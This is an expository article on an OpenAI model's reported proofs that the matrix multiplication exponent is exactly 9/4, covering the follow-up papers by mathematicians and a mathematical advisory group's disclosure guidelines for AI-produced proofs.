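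What they should do depends on whether a person understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: that person posts the paper, submits it to a journal and gives talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, AGMAI asks the company to publish the following for each result:

- the name of the model and the prompts it received;
- a chain of thought, which may be a summary;
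- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing;
- an explanation of how AI came to be used on that particular problem.

A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. Readers need both to calculate a meaningful success rate. The guidelines also ask for Lean proofs where possible, a thorough search of earlier literature, and publication in a repository that no AI company controls.

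AGMAI gives two main reasons. The first is that mathematicians normally understand and answer for what they publish, but an AI system can produce a proof that the person who prompted it can neither understand nor answer for. The group wants companies that publish such proofs to pay for the work of understanding them, and mathematicians to decide how that work is done. The second reason, which concerns private models, is fairness. Constantin quotes the group as fearing "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

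### OpenAI's reply and its record

OpenAI wrote on 6 October that it had drawn on the group's advice, but it did not agree to stop. It said it needed to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster, and that it was working to release the model. The reply is partly convincing, because existing benchmarks leave little room to measure a stronger model. But it does not answer the complaint about fairness. Until the model is public, only OpenAI can use it on open problems, and by the time mathematicians get it, the company may have solved many of the problems they would have liked to try.

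The Association for Human Mathematics went further in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), accusing OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advisory group's position and of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The first charge is fair with respect to the opening request. The second is harder to support, because the guidelines were written for companies that continue testing, and OpenAI partly followed several of their recommendations.

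The dates weaken the possible defence that OpenAI was only publishing a backlog. Much of the October collection already existed when AGMAI made its request on 29 September; the first Unique Games papers, for example, are dated six days earlier. But the manuscript that brought ω down to 9/4 is dated 2 October, three days after the request. The November paper followed eight weeks later, too late to be part of a backlog unless OpenAI had held back the lower bound.

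| AGMAI's recommendation | October release | November paper |
|---|---|---|
| No hard problems on private models | not followed | not followed |
| Name of the model | only "internal frontier model" | none |
| Prompts | for ten results | none known |
| Summary of the reasoning | for ten results | none known |
| Time taken | not given for each result | none known |
| Cost of computing | one average, in ChatGPT Pro hours | none known |
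| Choice of problems and failures | number of problems attempted | none known |
| Lean proof where possible | complete for 42% | published, with a narrower scope than the paper |
| Independent repository | no, OpenAI's own GitHub page | no, the same page |

OpenAI came closest to following the guidelines in how it published the papers. Constantin reports that it keeps every earlier version of a paper public and gives each one its own citation details. OpenAI said it was still looking at repositories run by the mathematical community. It also promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes about the results. AGMAI had asked that existing non-profit institutions, not AI companies, decide how to spend such money, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would decide.

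The October release only partly met the guidelines on reporting process. OpenAI published prompts and a summary of the reasoning for ten results, but not for the others. It did not name the model or give the time taken for any result, and it gave its computing figure only as an average over all results. The November paper seems to offer little or nothing on process that meets the guidelines. Its Lean files do include the standard description file that AGMAI had asked for, although Go Check Yourself notes that the file's status field still reads "unchecked". In October OpenAI had promised to improve the citations, explanations and presentation of future papers and to update its standards for disclosing major advances, but it did not specifically commit to publishing a prompt or a computing figure for each new result.

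## The October proof that 9/4 can be reached

OpenAI's model brought the upper bound down to 9/4 in two steps, eight days apart. The reference list of *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) dates *Complex Matrix Multiplication Below 2.258 and Rectangular Bounds* to 24 September 2026 and *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent* to 2 October. Xie notes in *What the Machine Invented* (2026) that the 9/4 argument covers matrices of complex numbers and is only 13 pages long.

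The proof compares matrix multiplication with polynomial multiplication, which takes few operations. The model showed that one large polynomial multiplication can perform a surprising amount of matrix multiplication, so matrix multiplication cannot take very many operations either.

### Polynomial multiplication

Take two polynomials with two coefficients each:

```
(x₀ + x₁t)(y₀ + y₁t) = x₀y₀ + (x₀y₁ + x₁y₀)t + x₁y₁t²
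```

Doing this directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough: x₀y₀, x₁y₁ and (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁). Subtracting the first two products from the third gives the middle coefficient. In general, multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes ab multiplications directly, but a + b − 1 are enough, which is also the number of coefficients in the product. It is enough to evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 values of t, multiply the two results for each value, and recover the product polynomial from these products.

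C(a,b) denotes the tensor of this task. Its three dimensions, which mathematicians call legs, stand for the first input, the second input and the output. C(2,2) has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells, four of which hold a 1.

The simplest case, C(1,b), links the family to matrix multiplication. It describes multiplying one number by a list of b numbers, which is the same as multiplying a 1-by-1 matrix by a 1-by-b matrix. Exchanging the roles of the inputs and the output gives two more tensors, and the three together generate the matrix multiplication tensor of any size. Matrix multiplication therefore corresponds to the edge of the family, where one polynomial has a single coefficient. The savings are largest in the middle, where a = b, and the proof has to connect these two cases.

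### Degeneration

The first two coefficients of the product above are x₀y₀ and x₀y₁ + x₁y₀. Computing just these two exactly takes three multiplications, but two are enough to approximate them as closely as we like. The two multiplications are x₀y₀ and (x₀ + εx₁)(y₀ + εy₁), where ε is a small number. Subtracting the first result from the second and dividing by ε gives x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + εx₁y₁, and the error term εx₁y₁ goes to zero as ε does.

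Degeneration makes this precise. A tensor T degenerates to a tensor S if linear maps on its three legs, with coefficients that may depend on ε, turn T into ε^d·S plus terms with higher powers of ε. Allowing such approximations does not change the exponent ω, and Doğan and colleagues include a short proof. When N copies of the tasks are combined, extracting the exact answer multiplies the amount of computation by a factor that grows only like N². The computation per copy is the Nth root of the total, and the Nth root of N² tends to 1 as N grows.

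The direct sum of two tensors describes doing both tasks on separate inputs, and their product describes nesting one task inside the other, as when the entries of a matrix are themselves matrices. The asymptotic rank of a tensor is the limit, as N grows, of the Nth root of the rank of its N-fold product with itself. For the 2-by-2 matrix multiplication tensor, it equals 2^ω.

### The asymptotic spectrum

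Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, from 1988, replaces the search for algorithms by a study of certain functions. Each function λ assigns a number to every tensor and obeys four rules:

- r independent multiplications have the value r;
- the value of a direct sum is the sum of the values;
- the value of a product is the product of the values;
- if T degenerates to S, the value of S is at most that of T.

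The asymptotic spectrum is the collection of all such functions. Strassen proved that the asymptotic rank of a tensor equals the largest value that any of these functions takes on it. One can therefore show that a tensor has small asymptotic rank by showing that every λ takes a small value on it, without knowing what the functions look like.

Under the rules, λ gives the number-times-list tensor of length n a value of the form n^p, where p depends on which leg holds the single number. The three possible exponents, p₁, p₂ and p₃, determine the value of the n-by-n matrix multiplication tensor, which is n^(p₁+p₂+p₃). The exponent ω is the largest value of p₁ + p₂ + p₃ over all λ. With t = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3, the goal is to prove that 3t is at most 9/4 for every λ.

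### Separating blocks that share an input

A computation often uses one input several times, for instance when it multiplies the same polynomial A by B₁, B₂ and B₃. The tensor then consists of blocks that share one leg and are separate on the other two. The blocks are not independent, so Strassen's rule for direct sums does not apply. The model's main step was a degeneration that makes them independent with very little loss.

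Suppose M blocks, numbered by h, share the first input. The construction takes L = 5M copies of the whole tensor and gives each variable an extra label, which is g for the shared input, u for the second input and v for the output. The aim is to keep only the terms with g = h, so that each block has its own version of the shared input.

Roots of unity remove most of the other terms. An Lth root of unity is a complex number whose Lth power is 1, and the L such numbers are evenly spaced around a circle. In copy r, the construction multiplies the variables by roots of unity chosen so that each term gains the factor ζ^(r(u − v + 2(g − h))), where ζ is a fixed Lth root. Adding all L copies makes a term's factors cancel, because they are evenly spaced around the circle, unless u − v + 2(g − h) = 0.

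Some unwanted terms survive this filter, for example those with g = 2, h = 1 and v = u + 2. Powers of ε remove them. The construction multiplies each variable of the shared input by ε^(g²), each variable of the second input by ε^(hu − h²), and each output variable by ε^(−hv). Every exponent depends on the labels of one leg only, as a degeneration requires. For a whole term the exponents add up to

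```
g² + hu − h² − hv  =  g² − h² + h(u − v)
                   =  g² − h² − 2h(g − h)
                   =  (g − h)²
```

where the second line uses the condition that the roots of unity imposed. A square is never negative, and this one is zero only if g = h. In the example, the exponents 4, u − 1 and −(u + 2) add up to 1. As ε goes to zero, every mismatched term therefore disappears, while the matched terms remain unchanged.

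What remains is a direct sum of all M blocks, and each block now appears M times in parallel with its own copy of the shared input. If p is the exponent that belongs to the shared leg, this gives

```
5M · λ(whole)  ≥  M^p · ( λ(block 1) + … + λ(block M) )
```

If M blocks have equal value, the value of the whole is at least M^p/5 times that of one block. The factor of 5 is the only loss, and it disappears when one applies the argument to a high power of the tensor and takes the root.

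That power contains many blocks, each a mixture of the original ones. If a fraction qᵢ of the factors in a mixture come from the original block Tᵢ, the number of such mixtures in the Nth power is about e^(N·H(q)), where H(q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ is the entropy of the fractions. The result is what Xie calls the shared-leg entropy inequality:

```
λ(T)  ≥  e^(p·H(q)) · λ(T₁)^q₁ · λ(T₂)^q₂ · … · λ(Tₘ)^qₘ
```

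The inequality holds for every choice of fractions. Averaging over the six orderings of the legs replaces p by t. Let s(T) be the geometric mean of λ over these orderings, raised to the power 1/t. With the best choice of fractions, the inequality becomes s(T) ≥ s(T₁) + … + s(Tₘ), so each block adds its full value of s even when it shares an input with another block.

### Three products from one

The other new piece is an identity that gets three polynomial products out of one. The case a = 2 shows how it works. Let A = a₀ + a₁z, and pack seven numbers into a single polynomial, three of them scaled by ε:

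```
G = p₀ + p₁z + ε(q₀z² + q₁z³ + q₂z⁴) + r₀z⁵ + r₁z⁶
```

The product A·G has eight coefficients.

| Power of z | Coefficient of A·G | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₀p₀ | A times (p₀ + p₁z) |
| 1 | a₀p₁ + a₁p₀ | A times (p₀ + p₁z) |
| 2 | a₁p₁ + εa₀q₀ | A times (p₀ + p₁z) |
| 3 | ε(a₀q₁ + a₁q₀) | middle of A times (q₀ + q₁z + q₂z²) |
| 4 | ε(a₀q₂ + a₁q₁) | middle of A times (q₀ + q₁z + q₂z²) |
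| 5 | a₀r₀ + εa₁q₂ | A times (r₀ + r₁z) |
| 6 | a₀r₁ + a₁r₀ | A times (r₀ + r₁z) |
| 7 | a₁r₁ | A times (r₀ + r₁z) |

The top three rows and the bottom three give two complete products, with errors that vanish as ε goes to zero. Dividing rows 3 and 4 by ε gives the two middle coefficients of a third product. This "middle product" takes three numbers in and gives two out, so its tensor is C(2,2) with the second input and the output exchanged. The large product takes eight multiplications, while three separate small ones take nine.

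For general a, one product of lengths a and 4a − 1 yields three of lengths a and a. All three share the input A, so the separation argument applies. Writing s(a,b) for s(C(a,b)), it gives

```
s(a, 4a − 1)  ≥  3·s(a, a)
```

A further degeneration turns two products of A with polynomials of length b into one product with a polynomial of length b + 1 and one with a polynomial of length b − 1. It comes from the representation theory of the group SL₂, the 2-by-2 matrices with determinant 1. In terms of s, it means 2·s(a,b) is at least s(a,b−1) + s(a,b+1). So s(a,b) is concave in b, meaning that each added coefficient raises it by no more than the one before.

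### From the inequalities to 9/4

The rest of the proof gives a lower bound on how fast s(a,a) grows. As b goes from a to 4a − 1, s(a,b) rises by at least 2·s(a,a) over 3a − 1 steps. The increases shrink as b grows, so the first is at least the average, which is at least about (2/3)·s(a,a)/a. Swapping the two polynomials doesn't change s, so the same bound holds for a step in a. Going from (a,a) to (a+1,a+1) takes one step in each direction, so s(a,a) grows by at least about (4/3)·s(a,a)/a. It therefore grows at least like a^(4/3).

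Polynomial multiplication is also cheap, which limits s(a,a) from above. Since 2a − 1 multiplications suffice, λ is at most 2a − 1, and s(a,a) is at most (2a − 1)^(1/t). Together the two bounds give

```
a^(4/3)  ≤  s(a, a)  ≤  (2a − 1)^(1/t)
```

For large a, this is possible only if 4/3 ≤ 1/t, so t is at most 3/4 and 3t is at most 9/4. The argument works for every λ in the spectrum, so ω is at most 9/4.

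The bound approaches 9/4 slowly as the polynomials get longer, and no finite length reaches it. Working out the steps exactly for a = 2 gives only ω ≤ 2.74. Polynomials with about 200 coefficients match the record of 2.371 that stood until September, and a million coefficients give only about 2.298.

### How the route differs from the laser method

The bounds near 2.371 all came from refinements of the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986 and used to reach 2.48, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). The method begins with a tensor whose blocks are small matrix products that share variables. One takes a high power of it and sets many variables to zero, until the remaining blocks share none and are therefore independent matrix products. Their number and size give a bound on ω. Setting variables to zero discards many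 blocks, because at most one block can keep each shared variable. Much of the later progress came from slightly reducing this loss.

OpenAI's separation keeps all the blocks and loses only the factor 5. However, it requires a more restricted starting tensor, because the blocks may share only one leg. Polynomial products with a common input have this form.

Doğan and colleagues measured how much the separation contributes by applying it to a tensor that Strassen published in 1987. The tensor represents multiplying a list of n numbers by a single number and taking the list's dot product with another list. Doing both directly takes 2n multiplications, but the tensor's asymptotic rank is only n + 1. The two blocks share the list and contribute n each, so (n + 1)^(3/ω) must be at least 2n. For n = 3 this gives ω ≤ 3·log 4/log 6, or about 2.321, which is already lower than every bound that researchers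 had obtained from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor since 1990. Polynomial multiplication lowered the bound further, to 2.25.

Researchers had known for a decade that the laser method could lower the bound on the exponent only so far. According to the online problem entry *Matrix Multiplication*, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall showed in 2015 that the analyses then in use could not prove a bound below 2.3725, and that a broad class of generalizations could not prove one below about 2.3078. Later refinements got just below 2.3725, but none came near 2.3078. The 2.258 bound of 24 September was already well below both limits.

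Many of the model's tools were standard, including Strassen's spectrum, evaluation of polynomials at many points, degeneration and the entropy count for high powers. Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans had already brought finite Fourier transforms into the subject. Xie searched the literature, found no earlier work that combined these tools to separate blocks with a shared leg, and classed the result as "new as a proof of an ω bound". Xie based these classifications on an AI model's reading of each manuscript and calls them provisional. The calculation with Strassen's tensor is stronger evidence that the separation was new, since anyone who had known the inequality could have broken the record in a few lines.

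### Why the proof contains no algorithm

By Strassen's theorem, the asymptotic rank equals the largest value of λ. The model proved its bound for every λ, so matrix multiplication identities with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 must exist. The argument does not produce such an identity or show how large the matrices have to be. Xie quotes the manuscript's phrase for this, "no competitive finite matrix size".

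The gap arises where the proof moves from functions to algorithms. The theorem behind that step shows that if no good algorithm existed, some λ would violate the bound. The manuscript proves the part it needs with a fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that an object exists without giving a way to compute it.

Xie found that several other proofs in the October release also show that something exists without constructing it. For instance, one proves that Hadwiger's conjecture, about colouring graphs, has a counterexample, but doesn't give an explicit graph.

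### What mathematicians changed

The proof was easy to rework because it was short and its parts were separable. By 9 November, Doğan and colleagues had listed seven other papers that simplified or extended it. Of the eight papers, including theirs, four best show which parts of the model's argument were essential.

Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every field. The Fourier step needs roots of unity of the right order, which some fields lack. The two-element field, for example, contains only 0 and 1. They replaced this step with a degeneration that uses up part of a polynomial multiplication tensor. Their version needs fewer than 2M copies instead of 5M. Doğan and colleagues credit Lü with a separate improvement to the separation step that also works in any characteristic.

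They also treated non-square matrices. The 2.258 manuscript had shown that an n-by-n^k matrix can be multiplied by an n^k-by-n matrix in close to n² operations for k up to 0.465, up from about 0.321. Amanov and colleagues raised this limit to k = 1/2. For larger k, their exponent is at most 1 + k + 1/(4k), which is again 9/4 for square matrices (k = 1).

To prove that no combination of the proof's degenerations can get below 9/4, they built a function on the possible combinations and showed that no permitted step increases its value. The function gives the n-by-n matrix multiplication tensor a value that corresponds to 9/4, so any chain of permitted steps that computes the matrix product must start from at least about n^(9/4) multiplications. The lower bound of 24 November also ruled out new kinds of degeneration.

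*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 27 October 2026) supplied what the original lacked. Doğan and colleagues describe the proof as constructive, with explicit algorithms whose exponents are arbitrarily close to 9/4.

Pass reached the same goal three days later by generalizing the three-for-one identity. His identity, like Strassen's, applies recursively to blocks. To multiply A by c + 1 polynomials P₁ to P₍c+1₎ with only c multiplications, Pass multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, each only one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. He then shifts the results and adds them up. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − z^c·AP₍c+1₎, and the other products follow one after another.

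If c is large enough, there are empty positions between these two remaining products. Pass fills them with coefficients of one more product, scaled by ε as in the table above. This gives c + 2 products from c multiplications. With c = 1 and a longer shift, this is exactly OpenAI's identity.

The gain of (c + 2)/c is small, so he amplifies it by working with polynomials in many variables. With two variables and c = 4, sixteen multiplications give 36 products, of which 26 have the form that the next stage needs. He then removes the requirement that all products share the input A, by interpolation instead of roots of unity, which costs less than a factor of two. Applying the construction to the rows, the columns and the inner dimension of the matrices shrinks all three at once. For a given c, the method reaches any exponent above

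```
(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)
```

This is 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it tends to 9/4 as c grows. The formula shows where 9/4 comes from. For large c, each step lengthens the polynomials by a fraction of about 3/c and increases the number of products by a fraction of 2/c. The ratio of these fractions tends to 3/2, and 3/2 times 3/2 is 9/4. Pass also worked out how good a packing would have to be to bring the exponent down to 2, but the November theorem implies that no such packing exists.

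Doğan and colleagues removed the asymptotic spectrum altogether and replaced the functions λ with a tensor value, an idea that goes back to Coppersmith and Winograd. The value directly measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from many copies of a tensor. Their version allows extra matrix products to help with the extraction, then divides out what those products contribute. The value adds up over blocks with a shared leg just as s does, and the steps from there to 9/4 are unchanged. They developed this approach independently of the other follow-up papers. The spectrum, the most abstract part of OpenAI's proof, was therefore convenient but not necessary, though every version needs some way to separate the blocks.

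### How these authors used AI

Pass says in his statement on AI use that he relied extensively on OpenAI's Codex, running Astra, to study the October manuscript, learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. He describes the main ideas as his own. Codex wrote and revised most of the text in response to his detailed prompts, and Anthropic's Claude commented on the draft.

Pass also credits Codex with the idea of evaluating polynomials at points of the form i + εj in the step that removes the shared input. Codex proposed this after he suggested a technique from the theory of error-correcting codes. The points are distinct, so they can carry different data, but they merge as ε goes to zero. Another AI system, Aristotle, wrote a Lean version of his result, about 3,600 lines long, in a single run. OpenAI's formalization of the 9/4 bound has about 20,700 lines, but it includes much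 general-purpose material.

The opening pages of the papers by Amanov and colleagues and by Doğan and colleagues contain no comparable statement, and the public record of Shpilka's report does not mention AI. These omissions are weak evidence about how they worked, because authors often put such statements at the end of a paper, as Pass did.

### What the finished proof reveals about the search

The published proof shows which facts it relies on, and the rewritten versions show which of those facts the theorem doesn't need. The published proof reveals much less about how the model found it. The model may have started its search with the spectrum, or it may have brought the spectrum in late to tidy up an argument about explicit degenerations, and either process could have produced the same 13 pages.

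Two manuscripts dated 24 September come from an earlier stage: the 2.258 paper and *Staggered extraction for exact matrix multiplication over every field*, which *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* also lists. The 2.258 paper already relied on identities for multiplying polynomials, so the model had found an alternative to the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor by then. The public record does not show how many other tensors it had tried, or whether it obtained the simple 2.321 bound first.

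Other parts of the October release show how much a finished paper can leave out. Xie's survey, which covers 38 of the 372 families, compares several manuscripts with OpenAI's reasoning summaries. According to the summary for the Unique Games Conjecture, the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a prompt about a different question. Readers of the paper alone would assume that someone had asked for a proof of the conjecture. In the family on Erdős's reciprocal-sum conjecture, which predicts regular patterns in certain sets of whole numbers, the summary includes a long first attempt that never became a complete proof. The idea that made the proof work appeared only in the second part, to repair losses that kept compounding.

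The summaries also cite sources that the papers omit. The summary for a result about the motion of charged particles cites work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the paper never mentions it. A missing reference in one of these papers therefore doesn't show that the model was unaware of the earlier work.

This matters for matrix multiplication because Xie identifies an uncited forerunner of the 9/4 proof too. A 2026 paper by Alman and Li on "Strassen calculus" used a similar argument with spectral functions, though only for bounds of the Coppersmith–Winograd type. The model may have read that paper during its run, seen it in training, or found the same approach independently. Xie's entries on the results just mentioned refer to reasoning summaries, but the entry on the 9/4 proof does not, which suggests that OpenAI did not publish one that could settle the question.

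## The November proof that nothing below 9/4 is possible

The October proof and the papers that reworked it did not rule out a faster algorithm based on an idea none of them had used. The paper of 24 November does. It assumes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 and uses that algorithm to build networks that are too small for the task they perform. Maier gives the fullest public outline of the argument outside the paper, but omits most of the calculations.

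### Why earlier lower bounds stopped at 2

The old bound ω ≥ 2 has a short proof using tensors, which also shows why the bound was so hard to improve. Doğan and colleagues flatten the tensor, a three-dimensional array, by cutting it into layers and laying them side by side to form an ordinary matrix. The rank of this matrix is never larger than the rank of the tensor. The tensor for multiplying 2-by-2 matrices is a 4 × 4 × 4 array, and it flattens to a 4-by-16 matrix of rank 4. So 2^ω is at least 4, and ω is at least 2.

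Using larger matrices does not improve the bound from flattening. The tensor for multiplying n-by-n matrices flattens to a matrix with n² rows, whose rank is at most n², so flattening gives only ω ≥ 2 for every n. A stronger bound has to use some property of matrix multiplication other than the size of its inputs and outputs.

### The argument in outline

The November proof uses reduction, a common way for computer scientists to show that a task is hard. They prove that a fast method for the task would also give a fast method for a second task already known to be hard. Here the second task is element distinctness, which means deciding whether all the words in a list are different, and the measure of difficulty is the number of nodes in a tensor network.

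1. A sorting network provides a tensor network that tests a list for repeated words.
2. Suppose that ω is below 9/4. Then some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin, and one can use it to rebuild the distinctness network with fewer nodes, again and again.
3. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for every network that tests for distinctness.
4. After enough rounds of rebuilding, the network would be smaller than this minimum. That is impossible, so ω is at least 9/4.

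Most of the work is in steps 2 and 3, which are independent of each other. Step 3 does not involve matrix multiplication.

### Tensor networks with three legs per node

A tensor network is a graph with a small tensor at each node. An edge between two nodes stands for an index they share, and edges with a free end carry the inputs. To evaluate the network, one assigns a value to every internal edge, multiplies the matching entries from all the nodes, and sums these products over all possible assignments.

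In the November proof's networks, every index is a single bit and every node has at most three legs, so a node is a table of at most eight numbers. The network below tests whether two 2-bit words, a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, differ.

```
a₁ ── X ── b₁
      │ e
      D
      │ f
a₂ ── X ── b₂
```

Each node X has the entry 1 if its vertical leg is 1 and the two input bits differ, or if its vertical leg is 0 and they agree. Its other entries are 0. The node D has two legs, with the entry 0 if both are 0 and the entry 1 otherwise. The value of the network is

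```
Σ X(a₁, b₁, e) · D(e, f) · X(a₂, b₂, f)      (over e, f = 0, 1)
```

The words 01 and 11 differ in their first bits, so only e = 1 contributes. Their second bits agree, so only f = 0 contributes. D(1, 0) is 1, so the network's value is 1. For two equal words, e and f are both 0, and the value is 0.

In this example only one assignment contributes for any given input. In general many can, and their contributions can cancel, which cannot happen in ordinary circuits. Go Check Yourself proved that any circuit with n input bits and s two-input gates can be converted into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so a lower bound for networks also implies one for Boolean circuits.

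Matrix multiplication can also be written as a network. Entry (i, k) of AB is the sum over j of A's entry (i, j) times B's entry (j, k), so the network has two nodes, A and B, joined by an edge for the index j. If the matrices have 2^m rows and columns, that edge is a bundle of m one-bit edges. A better way of multiplying matrices can therefore give a better way of building a network.

### Testing a list for repeats

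The simplest test for repeated words compares every pair, which takes 523,776 comparisons for 1,024 words. Sorting the list first takes less work, because equal words are then next to each other and 1,023 comparisons of neighbours are enough.

A sorting network sorts with a fixed pattern of comparators. Each comparator takes the words in two given positions and puts the smaller one first. Because the pattern does not depend on the data, one can turn it directly into a circuit or a tensor network. Five comparators sort four words:

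| Comparator | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 6, 3, 5, 3 |
| positions 1 and 2 | 3, 6, 5, 3 |
| positions 3 and 4 | 3, 6, 3, 5 |
| positions 1 and 3 | 3, 6, 3, 5 |
| positions 2 and 4 | 3, 5, 3, 6 |
| positions 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 5, 6 |

The two 3s are now neighbours. This is the smallest interesting case of a well-known design by Kenneth Batcher, which can sort 1,024 words with 24,063 comparators.

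For very long lists, some networks sort N words with a constant times N·log₂ N comparators. If there are N = 2^w words of 2w bits each, that is a constant times w comparators per word, and each comparator needs a number of nodes proportional to w. Each word has 2w bits, so the network has a constant times w nodes per input bit. This network is a natural starting point for the rounds of compression.

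### The distinctness theorem

The distinctness theorem, in Section 2 of the November paper, is about lists of 2^w words of 2w bits each, or 2w·2^w input bits in total. For w = 10, that is 1,024 words of 20 bits, or 20,480 input bits. At this word length, a random list could easily have repeats or not. The number of possible words is the square of the number of words in the list, so the probability of no repeats is about 61%.

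According to the theorem, there is a number η above zero such that, for all sufficiently large w, every network that tests such a list has more than

```
(number of input bits) · w^η
```

nodes. Since w is roughly the logarithm of the number of input bits, the minimum grows only slightly faster than the input. Sorting shows that η cannot be larger than 1.

Nobody knows the value of η. Go Check Yourself found that the Lean proof sets η = σ/15, where σ is another positive constant, but that it shows by contradiction that η exists, so it gives no numerical value.

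The theorem also covers a single network that tests t separate lists. Such a network needs more than t times the bound for one list, in nodes, even if it shares work between the lists. This strengthens the result, because doing tasks together can save work even when they have no input in common. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage gave an example with two tasks. One is to multiply each of four numbers by each of four others, which takes 16 multiplications, and the other is to compute the dot product of two other lists of nine numbers each, which takes nine. Separately the tasks take 25 multiplications, but 17 are enough to approximate both together as closely as one likes.

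Fast matrix multiplication methods save the most computation when they handle many copies of a task together. The reduction needs to rule out such savings, and a lower bound for one list would not do so. If the compressed network tested a thousand lists at once, it could use less computation per list than the single-list bound.

### What a faster algorithm does to other tensors

An old result of Strassen's makes it plausible that an algorithm for multiplying matrices could help to shrink a network that compares words, though the connection is not obvious. A tensor with three legs of size n has asymptotic rank at most n^(2ω/3), whatever numbers it contains. *Beyond Bilinear Complexity* (Brand, Curticapean and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this bound based on graphs. The usual algebraic proof is also short.

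Let T be any such tensor, describing a task with two inputs of n numbers each and n outputs. One way to perform the task is to multiply every number in the first input by every number in the second and then form the outputs as weighted sums of these n² products. The first step is the multiplication of an n-by-1 matrix by a 1-by-n matrix, so T is no harder than that. Exchanging the roles of the legs shows that T is also no harder than multiplying a 1-by-n matrix by an n-by-n matrix, or an n-by-n matrix by an n-by-1 matrix. Nesting the three tasks gives

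```
T × T × T  is no harder than multiplying two n²-by-n² matrices
```

Asymptotically, the matrix product takes (n²)^ω = n^(2ω) multiplications. Three copies of T take no more than this, so each takes at most n^(2ω/3).

| If ω were | Any tensor with legs of size n would cost at most about |
|---|---|
| 3 | n² |
| 2.371 | n^1.581 |
| 9/4 | n^1.5 |
| 2 | n^1.333 |

A lower matrix multiplication exponent therefore reduces the computation needed for every three-legged tensor, including those unrelated to matrices. A piece of a tensor network is such a tensor if three bundles of edges leave it. If its rank is low, one can replace it with three tables joined at a single new index, which takes fewer values when the rank is lower.

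Strassen's bound can also give a lower bound on ω. If a tensor with legs of size n had asymptotic rank n^1.5, then 2ω/3 would be at least 3/2, and ω at least 9/4. Flattening cannot prove that a tensor has asymptotic rank this high, because it never gives a lower bound above n when the legs have size n. The November proof instead relies on the hardness of a list problem.

### From a triangle to 9/4

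The November proof gets the number 9/4 from geometry; Strassen's bound does not single it out from other possible values of ω. According to Maier, the paper assigns each tensor a "price" that behaves like a distance between the locations of shared indices. A distance is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third place is never shorter than the direct route. The amounts of work in nested tasks multiply, so their logarithms add up, like the lengths of successive stretches of road.

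Matrix multiplication has three shared indices. The matrix A has entries labelled by i and j, B by j and k, and the product by i and k. If the indices are drawn as the corners of a triangle, each matrix lies along one side. Maier reports that the critical configuration for this triangle is a tripod, with three equal arms joining the corners to a common centre.

The rules for distances explain why the arms are equal. Put the three corners at distance 1 from one another and choose any meeting point, at distances x, y and z from them. The way from one corner to another through the meeting point cannot be shorter than the direct way, so

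```
x + y ≥ 1,   y + z ≥ 1,   x + z ≥ 1
```

Adding the three inequalities and halving the result gives x + y + z ≥ 3/2. The sum equals 3/2 only if x, y and z are all 1/2.

Maier states that the tripod yields 9/4 but does not reproduce the calculation. The value matches the square of the tripod's total length, (3/2)² = 9/4, and 3/2 is also the exponent that Strassen's bound gives for a general three-legged tensor when ω = 9/4. Pass's algorithm from October also contains the product 3/2 × 3/2. Neither Maier nor Brand and colleagues connect the tripod with Strassen's bound, and the paper may derive 9/4 differently.

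### Sphere tensors, sorting and table lookup

The price explains when compression should be possible. Carrying it out requires actual networks built from nodes with at most three one-bit legs. Maier writes that most of the 111 pages are devoted to building these networks, using special "sphere tensors" and sorting and table lookup inside tensor networks. He does not define the sphere tensors. Judging only by the name, their entries may depend on whether points lie at a given distance from a centre, which would match the idea of price as distance.

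Sorting and table lookup are standard techniques in circuit design, and they work well together. Suppose a network has to look up 1,024 addresses in a table of 1,024 entries. A fixed network cannot jump to an address, so each lookup has to be wired to every entry the address might select. Separate lookups therefore involve 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, pairs of addresses and entries.

Sorting avoids most of this. The network combines the addresses and the table entries into one list of 2,048 items and sorts it by address, which puts each request next to the matching entry. It then copies the entry to the requests beside it and sorts everything back into the original order. Batcher's design needs 58,367 comparators for each of the two sorts, or about 117,000 in total. The saving grows with the number of requests, so the technique suits a construction that handles many lists together.

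The proof can therefore use sorting both to provide the first distinctness test and to help assemble the compressed versions. In the second use, the nodes needed for sorting count towards the size of the new network, so a round of compression succeeds only if it saves more nodes than sorting adds.

### Where the two results collide

Let c(w) be the smallest number of nodes per input bit that a network needs to test lists of 2^w words, when it can process any number of lists together. Sorting shows that c(w) is at most a constant times w, and the distinctness theorem shows that it is at least w^η for large w. These bounds are compatible, and without a further assumption we know only that c(w) lies between them.

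An algorithm that beats 9/4 by a fixed margin would destroy this balance. Each round of compression would start from the previous round's network and reduce its complexity. Maier does not say how much a round reduces it, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If each round lowered the exponent of w by a tenth, the complexity would fall from w to w^0.9, then to w^0.81, and so on. Even if η were only 0.01, the exponent would drop below it in the 44th round.

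For large enough w, the network after round 44 would have fewer nodes than any network for this task can have. The constant factors from each round do not change this, because the number of rounds is fixed while w can grow without limit. This is a contradiction, so the assumption about the algorithm is false.

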